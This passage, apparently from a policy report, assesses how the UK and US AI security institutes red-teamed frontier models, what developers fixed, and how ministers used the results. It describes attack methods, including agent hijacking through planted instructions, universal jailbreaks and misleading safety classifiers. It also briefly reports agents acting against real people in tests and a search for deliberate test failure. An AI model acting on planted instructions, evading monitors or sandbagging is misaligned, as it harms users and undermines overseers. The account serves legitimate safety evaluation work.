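The Cabinet Office first responded with a bland statement that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. As more reports appeared, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Even a law requiring companies to submit models might not have helped Britain, because Anthropic could then have had to break either the British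 law or an American instruction.

According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as permission for American developers to give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The companies still had to choose to do so. Reuters had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the account of how Britain regained access rests on the Telegraph's reporting alone.

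The day after the report, Narayan was due to give a speech in London warning that the companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The Trump administration largely preferred self-regulation. If the reports are right, Britain regained access while still disagreeing publicly with Washington, although any private terms would not have appeared in a speech.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a good technical team is enough to keep access. Between August and October, the institute's access fell and then reportedly recovered, while its staff and methods stayed roughly the same. Changes in expertise therefore can't explain either shift, though political decisions can. It remains unclear whether Narayan would have succeeded on behalf of a weaker institute. American officials had some reason to want British testing to continue, because the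 two countries had been sharing methods and results since 2024 and the British team could do work that the American one didn't have the people to do. None of the reports explains why the White House changed its mind.

### Models released since the reversal

Two major releases in November allow a check on whether access returned in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the first on 9 November. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the model's system card, in which a developer reports its safety tests, and listed a section on testing by the UK institute. Anthropic's previous card was dated the day of release and reported tests from before deployment, so the UK institute very probably had the new model before the public did.

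That section is in the alignment part of the card. The institute's inclusion there is good evidence that it was working with Anthropic again, but does not establish that it had enough time or the right version of the model for its hacking and biology tests.

The evidence on OpenAI is stronger about the kind of access AISI had and weaker about when AISI got it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the model's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not planted any route for an attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI gave AISI far more access than an ordinary customer gets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run,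 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The institute may well have started before the release, because two weeks is a short time to run attacks on a whole network, check the results and write a paper. Alternatively, it could have prepared everything using GPT-6 Astra and added the newer model at the end. All three models in the published comparison came from OpenAI. The comparison did not include Mythos 5.2, then the strongest model Anthropic had released, but the institute wrote that it expected to test other laboratories' frontier models.

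## What developers changed after government testing

Outsiders can judge an institute's credibility with developers by whether those companies fix the weaknesses it reports, cite its findings in public, trust it with more sensitive material and come back with their next model. Fixes are the best evidence because they take engineering time, while a company can share its model and praise the testers without changing anything.

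Two company posts from 12 September 2025 give the most detailed accounts of fixes: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| Tester | What they tested | Weaknesses reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Within one business day |
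| UK institute | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed reports | not given |
| Both institutes | Classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models | Several kinds, no total | not given |

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and use a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave the American institute early access, which helped its team understand how the system worked. The team attacked the product after its public release and, in July 2025, found two previously unknown flaws of a kind familiar from ordinary software.

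The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

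This is good evidence for the value of mixing skills in the team. A conventional security tester might have judged the two flaws harmless, and a machine learning researcher might never have found them. It also shows that a small team can be useful, since the American institute had a fraction of Britain's budget. But the fix came after the release, so customers had been using a product with both flaws.

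### Four months on OpenAI's biological safeguards

The UK institute's work with OpenAI lasted much longer. From May 2025 its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. They continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week.

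OpenAI gave the testers its internal guidance on biological misuse, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for dangerous content, which helped them work out why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so the testers could continue, and built special configurations to follow up on what they found.

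In response to the testers' reports, OpenAI fixed product settings that had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. It also corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, trained some classifiers further, and used the institute's jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of change.

By OpenAI's account, the UK institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours. The institute can take credit for finding the faults it reported, but it is impossible to say how much of the overall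 improvement came from its work.

Some of the failures the testers found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover without the testers' privileged access. That is a reason to give testers such access, but it also means that a dozen reports do not show that criminals were about to exploit a dozen flaws.

### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect and block jailbreaks. The tests covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and took place before and after release. Government testers found ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the classifiers about them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection systems to deal with others.

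One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness, because the company decided that blocking that particular attack would not be enough. This is the most substantial change that either company attributed to government testing in the two posts.

Other parts of Anthropic's account are weaker evidence of change. The testers had built software that automatically improves attacks, and had recently used it to produce an effective universal jailbreak. In September 2025, Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards and had not completed a fix. The company also called the institutes' advice on evidence, monitoring and rapid response "invaluable", but did not name any change it made as a result. It also did not separate the American findings from the British ones.

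### Why a standing team helps

Developers change their safeguards after every successful attack, so testers have to start again on a new version. A team that remembers the previous version can see whether the developer has removed the cause of a weakness or only blocked one example of it. Both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more than single evaluations. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical times, which would be difficult with a panel that meets every few months.

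A permanent team can also develop new attacks between tests. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Old attacks remain useful too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried known jailbreaks on the new model to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

Trust also takes time to build. Anthropic gave government testers its safeguard designs, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers. The same material would be useful to an attacker, so a company has good reason to share it only with people it knows. The material has since become more sensitive. By July 2026 the UK institute was attacking the internal monitors that help frontier AI companies supervise their own systems.

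The institute's 24-month contracts fit poorly with this, although colleagues and good records can preserve some of what a leaver knew.

Private organisations can also provide standing teams. Four tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI explained their value in much the same way, saying they had learned its policies and refined their attacks over several launches. Like government teams, they could see more of the safeguards than ordinary customers can. Anthropic also uses public bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws and produce a larger and more varied set of reports.

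The main difference between a government team and a contractor is that the government team can also use its findings to inform officials. A contractor could find the same jailbreak, but officials might never hear of it. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes two purposes for the work: helping developers strengthen their systems and helping governments understand the risks.

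### Counting the fixes

Official figures for the UK institute's work are larger than the companies' but vaguer. Beaumont reported at the end of 2025 that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". That is plausible, since OpenAI alone acknowledged more than a dozen reports, but Beaumont did not say how many vulnerabilities were fixed. The AI minister went further in a written answer to Parliament in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), saying that developers had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, but gave no figure or examples.

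DSIT's account of the institute's performance in its annual report for 2025–26 gives the number of models tested but not the number of vulnerabilities found or fixed. The department singles out the publication of a report on AI trends as a key achievement. The only indicator for the part of its work that includes the institute is the percentage of adults who encounter potentially harmful content online, which could rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

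Attackers found a much larger number of vulnerabilities, 62,000, in an exercise targeting AI agents that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. In June 2026 Narayan cited the same study as having identified "tens of thousands". The figure does not show that developers fixed them, and adding it to the work with OpenAI and Anthropic would make the institute's influence look thousands of times greater than the documented cases support.

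NIST also announced that the companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from the American institute's research and evaluations, and referred readers to the two company posts. The posts are not independent checks, since they praised the institutes and the institutes then cited them as evidence of their own success. Their descriptions of particular faults and changes are still valuable, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a flaw in its own product.

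Companies also choose which findings to publish, and may prefer those that led to a successful fix. They have political reasons to praise the testers as well. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a stronger American institute to lead frontier testing, as part of a single national system in place of differing state laws. That argument is more persuasive if the institute looks effective.

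Secrecy makes it harder to check what developers changed. In its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it would keep even details of its methods confidential, to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. But the institute could publish, without helping an attacker, how many serious weaknesses it had reported, how many the developer had fixed and how many fixes it had retested.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

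OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The company's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), says that UK testers needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards on hacking requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had given the testers, including tasks that an agent carries out over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that check, and its account of the test mentions no delay. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the same sequence from the UK institute's side, which supports OpenAI's account.

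In separate tests by outside specialists, the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that those testers had found and verified. This does not show that OpenAI had stopped the institute's attacks. In 2025 the institute had been able to attack, wait for a repair and attack again. With GPT-5.5 it could not attack again, so it could not check whether a repair worked.

The institutes also tested what GPT-5.5 could do without its usual refusals. The model completed the UK institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The American testers found GPT-5.5 better at hacking than earlier GPT models.

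OpenAI added protections against large-scale searches for software flaws and against combining several flaws in one attack. It says tests of the model's capabilities informed these safeguards, but does not say whose. Its own staff and the security company Irregular had examined the same capabilities, so the government results may have changed the design or merely confirmed a decision OpenAI would have made anyway.

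### Did testing change any release plans?

The clearest change to a release plan was the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. It then released the model first to a small group of partners, having told officials about their participation.

OpenAI attributes this to the government's request rather than to a finding by the American institute. The institute's tests may have informed the request, but so may many other things. OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, since the export ban on Anthropic's best models had come two weeks earlier. The case shows that a government can change a launch, but it is very little evidence about whether good testers can.

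In September, OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covered automated attacks, SecureBio's work and the four private organisations. It mentioned no government testers, although the UK institute had tested the model that week. OpenAI may have left the institute out because the institute had suspended its most sensitive hacking tests after the July incident. The omission is weak evidence that the institute had lost credibility, because testers can influence a model without appearing in that part of the report.

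After the July incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The company cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour.

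The institute probably deserves little credit for the lower rate. Much of the training for Mythos 5.1 had presumably finished before the institute published its incident report, because Anthropic launched the model only four weeks later. The changes to containment and monitoring are easier to connect to the incident, though Anthropic was also responding to other cases in which its models had reached real systems.

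Anthropic then withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from the testers. The reason seems more likely to be politics than dissatisfaction with the testers, and in September Ticong noted that neither side had said the relationship was over.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, had questioned this approach in May 2024. Its paper *Safety first?*, which drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations, argued that tests of a model cannot establish that products built on it are safe, because safety depends on who uses a product and where. Drug regulators can judge a medicine because they know fairly precisely how doctors will use it, whereas a general-purpose model might end up in almost any product.

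The critique also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute approves of one version of a model but the public gets another. The difference matters because a small change can override a model's safety features. The long collaborations of 2025 partly addressed this concern, because the testers examined complete products and continued testing after release. The GPT-5.5 case supports the warning, since the institute never managed to check the safeguards in the final configuration.

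Access has improved since the critique, which described testers as usually able to do little more than send a model questions. The companies later shared unprotected models and internal documents. But neither company's 2025 list of what it provided includes training data, which the Ada Lovelace Institute considered necessary for judging what a model might be able to do.

Its criticism that evaluations suit companies better than the public is also still partly valid. The UK institute used OpenAI's definition of biological misuse in 2025, and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak test. This is a reasonable way to test whether a company's safeguards enforce its own rules, but not whether those rules are strict enough or cover the harms that matter most to other people.

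The most important objection was that the UK institute could not block a model's release or require changes before it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the UK institute and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to keep dangerous products off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared voluntary testing to a system in which a drug company sets the standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It expected a proper system to cost more than £100 million a year, with industry perhaps paying part.

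The UK institute says it offers findings and does not certify safety. Months before the critique, it had called safety testing a "nascent science", and Ilott and Leung wrote that November that the institute never endorses a model as safe. This is a good answer to the argument that evaluations cannot prove safety, because the institute does not claim that they can. Certificates might do harm if customers trusted them more than the science justified. In 2025 the institute was still finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a rule that allowed no vulnerabilities would have blocked them all.

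The institute cannot make a developer act on a finding. If a company ignores one, the institute can tell ministers or publish it. Companies might share less with a tester that could stop their launches, and the frank weekly meetings of 2025 might have been harder to arrange with a regulator. Drug companies do give regulators confidential data, though, because the law requires it. Short of licensing every model, a law could require developers to let the institute retest a serious weakness before release. That would have allowed the missing check on GPT-5.5 without asking the institute to declare the model safe.

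## What ministers and officials did with the institutes' judgment

A test score becomes useful to a minister when the same team has given the same tasks to earlier models and can show how fast the scores are rising. For that trend to affect decisions, someone has to judge what it means outside the test, such as for a hospital's computer network, and get that judgment to a person who can act on it.

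### The route to the Prime Minister

For about a year, the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and could explain the tests to him without several layers of officials simplifying them first. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung expressed worry about how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

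A prime minister whose adviser helps to run the institute is less likely to hear that its tests are flawed. The arrangement also depended on one person, Leung. When Leung left both jobs, the institute's directors still had access to the Prime Minister, because by then the institute was part of the Prime Minister's office.

Outsiders can judge only a small part of the advice. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explained that the institute had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. Members of Parliament had less access to the institute than ministers did. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director in September that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

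The American institute's route was less secure. In August 2026 IFP was still urging Congress to empower it to advise senior officials directly.

### Two years of tests in one report

The UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, the latest of them released that October. These were the main results at the time:

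| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | About 50% |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts, 2022 | Up to 60% better than experts |
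| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Staff normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. For the second row, they used METR's method of finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The lengths are approximate because they are experts' estimates of how long a human expert would need.

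The biology percentages are relative to the experts' scores. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's questions, so "60% better" means a score of about 61%. On questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored roughly 83%, which is almost 90% higher.

In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with those who had only the internet. The 95% range was 2.8 to 7.9, which is probably wide for a policy decision, but even the lower figure is a large effect. This result matters more to a minister than an exam score, because the worry is what a person might do. Writing workable instructions is still a long way from carrying them out. The AI Security Institute also reported that novices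 could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no success rates.

The institute did not name the models, so readers could not see which companies had the weakest safeguards. Officials could presumably ask.

### What the press release added

The jailbreak comparison in the last row covers only two models and one kind of misuse. The institute warned that progress was uneven, that some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

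Ministers' communications staff described the comparison more positively. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented it as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations and referred to "huge strides". It mentioned that every system remained vulnerable, but someone who read only the announcement would have been more reassured than the tests justified.

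The announcement also claimed that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute itself claimed only that it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately fail tests without being told to. It had searched more than 2,700 transcripts for deliberate failure using an automated monitor, which it acknowledged might have missed some cases.

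### How well the assessments held up

In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would be able to complete tasks of nearly three hours after a year at the first rate, and almost six hours at the second.

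Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend. The tests were also starting to become too easy for the models. In 2025 the institute had seen a model complete an expert-level hacking task for the first time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of such tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

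If a minister had used the December report as a forecast, it would have been badly wrong within months. The institute had told readers not to use it that way, had called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, and had warned that it might be underestimating what models could do. These caveats were right about the direction of the error, but a department that planned its cyber defences around the headline number would still have moved too slowly.

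The December statement about harmful behaviour held up less well. Seven months later, agents under test acted against real people in the incident that UK AISI disclosed. The models were newer, so the incident does not show that the statement was false when ministers made it, but the statement had been little guide to how the next generation of models would behave.

The estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones did better. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the developer can't later withdraw it or repair its safeguards. In the Trends Report the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' benchmarks. It published its own comparison for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models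 released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Officials can readily use this advice. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, they have perhaps half a year before criminals can download a similar one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models were much cheaper to run and that attackers could easily get round their safeguards. The borrowed benchmarks had already given nearly the same range, so the institute's own tests mainly established that it held for hacking and that the gap there was closing.

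### The warning to businesses in April 2026

The quickest use of a test result followed the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute found the model substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

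Two weeks later Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told reporters that the evaluation had made other countries keen to learn from the institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she also promised to publish best practice on evaluating models that July.

Ministers might well have sent the letter without the institute's judgment, since Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published his own warning at the same time. The institute could check Anthropic's claims, which was useful because a company may have commercial reasons to make a model sound formidable. Still, asking businesses to improve their security is an easy step for a government to take.

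### American evaluations of Chinese models

The American institute's best-known published advice was about foreign competitors. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

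In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. When the testers used a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

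Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the results to declare that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security findings did give buyers reason for caution, but his phrase "far behind" overstated the American lead. By the British institute's figures, the best open models were six to ten months behind in hacking during most of 2025, and NIST found smaller gaps outside hacking and software.

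The choice of tests also favoured the conclusion. A test for one foreign government's narratives tends to make that country's models look bad, and the evaluation had no matching test for American political bias. The cost comparison had a similar weakness. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That helps a customer choosing between those two models, but it does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

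The institute later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and again found it behind the leading American models. Since June 2026 the White House's ban on publishing evaluations has kept newer results from the public.

It is difficult to find a decision that these evaluations changed. Reuters reported in March 2025 that parts of the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, had banned DeepSeek from government devices. The evaluation came six months later, so it may have helped officials defend the ban but did not lead to it.

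### The letter of 29 November 2026

The UK institute's most prominent advice was a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Nobody knew how far it would go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

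The directors concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", potentially causing serious harm, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer about current safety research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for substantially more capable systems.

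They also gave Burnham the institute's shrinking estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

The AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on the subject the same day that Burnham made the letter public. The primer describes AI agents that write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute thought progress could slow down as well as speed up.

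### Before the Liaison Committee

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons select committees to question the Prime Minister. He read out two passages of the letter, including both statements of uncertainty. He then presented four principles, which he called the start of a conversation about global guardrails:

- People must keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
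- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and might work inside the laboratories.
- Governments and developers should aim for the greatest benefit from AI and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Public accounts of the letter dropped some of its caution. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham finishes quoting the letter and adds in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", but the Reuters story in the Straits Times attributes that phrase to the institute. Burnham also spoke of an approaching "tipping point", which is more definite than the passages he read out.

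In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed the government's next steps. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and would offer the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent, but announced no penalty for those that refused.

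### How much of this needed a testing team?

The institute produced the letter's hacking figures itself, which it could do only because it had run comparable tests on successive models. Its own work also supported its doubts about safety techniques, because it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested.

The central warning had less of this support. How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic or OpenAI depends on what happens inside those companies. The institute had tested models on simplified AI research tasks, which show whether a model has some of the necessary skills but not how much faster a laboratory works because of it. The primer discusses what evidence would help governments track this, which suggests they did not yet have it. The directors were therefore right to be uncertain, and a well-informed panel might have reached the same conclusion from what companies and independent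 evaluators had made public.

Expert panels had influenced ministers before. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, relied on the International AI Safety Report for the warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A group of experts under Yoshua Bengio wrote the report, but the UK institute provides its secretariat, so it isn't fully separate from the institute's own work.

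Writing the four principles did not require a testing team. Byrne's committee of MPs, which had never tested a model, had published many of the same ideas two weeks earlier.

The letter is also unlikely to have caused the change in policy, because Burnham received it on a Sunday and presented four principles, a Cabinet committee and plans for an international agreement the next afternoon. Officials must have prepared most of that beforehand. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he faced questions in the Commons the same month about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute and about an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction. On the Saturday before the hearing he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.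 He told MPs that his intervention came from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders as well as from the institute.

A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham thought AI had probably helped the attackers. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham ordered reviews of government cyber defences, probably more because of these events than because of any evaluation. The £500 million he cited for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils came from a Budget that preceded the letter.

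The institute's staff may have shaped all this in earlier private briefings, which outsiders can't see. The public evidence suggests that the letter affected how Burnham described the risk more than what he decided. It gave him a short official statement, from people who test the models, that he could read aloud without relying on the companies' word. That had some value, because a prime minister who repeated Amodei's fears would have invited the reply that Anthropic was advertising its own products.

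### The law that ministers did not pass

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation, that it intended to establish suitable requirements for those companies. No bill had followed by August 2026, when Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged the new Prime Minister to keep the promise.

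Over those two years the institute's technical team grew and its estimates of AI models' hacking ability rose sharply. If better information were enough to produce action, the case for a bill should have strengthened every few months. Ritchie argues that it did, because a proposal based on hypothetical abilities in 2024 could now be based on real ones.

Ministers gave other considerations more weight than the evidence. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed strict regulation. Britain also wanted investment from the companies it would regulate. When Burnham took office in July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation. Within weeks, the White House showed how easily it could interrupt British testing.

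Delaying a law can be reasonable. A law drafted in 2024 might have set thresholds and tests that made little sense by 2026. Ministers may also have understood the institute's advice and decided that the costs of regulating were too high. The institute did not force them to decide whether to legislate, since it made no policy recommendations in the Trends Report. Its voluntary work with companies may even have eased the pressure for a law, because ministers could point to vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed.

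The announcements of 30 November included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services, data centres and suppliers of managed IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham's office mentioned no bill on frontier models. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was advising people to open a second bank account in case of an attack.

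## Governments and outsiders that took another route

Britain built a large technical team but passed no law requiring developers to supply their models. The European Union passed a law, then recruited a small team to enforce it. Other governments convened expert panels or paid universities, and a few non-profits built testing teams with private money. If these bodies achieved as much as the British institute, a government might not need to employ its own testers.

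The table sets them beside the UK institute. The sums of money cover different periods, so they show only the rough scale.

| Body | Staff or members | Money | Access to unreleased models | Clearest public effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | About 200, over 100 of them technical | £66 million a year | Yes, if companies agree | Developers fixed faults it reported |
| UK taskforce's advisory board | 7 appointed by September 2023 | not given | None known | None known |
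| US National AI Advisory Committee | 27 at the start | not given | None known | Recommendations to the president |
| UN High-level Advisory Body | 39 | not given | None known | A UN scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | not given | Relies on others' tests | Shared account of the evidence for some 30 countries |
| Canada's institute | Many outside researchers | C$50 million | not given | Research grants |
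| Japan's institute | not given | not given | not given | Guides to testing |
| Singapore's institute | A university centre | $37 million to set up | not given | Led tests in ten languages |
| South Korea's institute | About 30 planned | not given | not given | Part in joint tests |
| France's institute | Staff of existing bodies | not given | not given | Part in joint tests |
| EU AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit | €46.5 million to set up | Can request it by law | Formal demands for information |
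| METR | Six placed inside Anthropic | $71 million pledged in six months | Yes, if companies agree | Estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

### Boards that gave advice

The UK taskforce had an advisory board as well as researchers. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists seven appointees, including Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and a senior doctor. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ. A researcher new from DeepMind would have struggled to get these officials' attention, so the board may have been more useful for its contacts than for its knowledge of machine learning. It gave its advice in private, and no public decision clearly came from it.

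Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee through a 2020 law to advise the president. Its first 27 members, appointed in 2022, came from technology companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. In their first annual report, in May 2023, they urged the government to fill vacant AI posts and encourage organisations to use NIST's framework for managing risk. They also covered jobs and international cooperation, and a subcommittee looked at AI in policing. A committee that includes trade unionists and civil rights specialists is better placed than a team of engineers to discuss whether the police should use facial recognition, because a hacking test can't answer that question.

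The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was broader still, with 39 members from 33 countries. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its report, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives, and only seven had joined all of them. The members proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025.

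That is a larger effect than most of the institutes' test results have had, and the UN body achieved it without testing an unreleased model. But its members were advising on how countries should organise their discussions, and for that they mainly needed many countries to accept them as representative. They could not have told a health minister whether a new model could break into a hospital's network.

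### The International AI Safety Report

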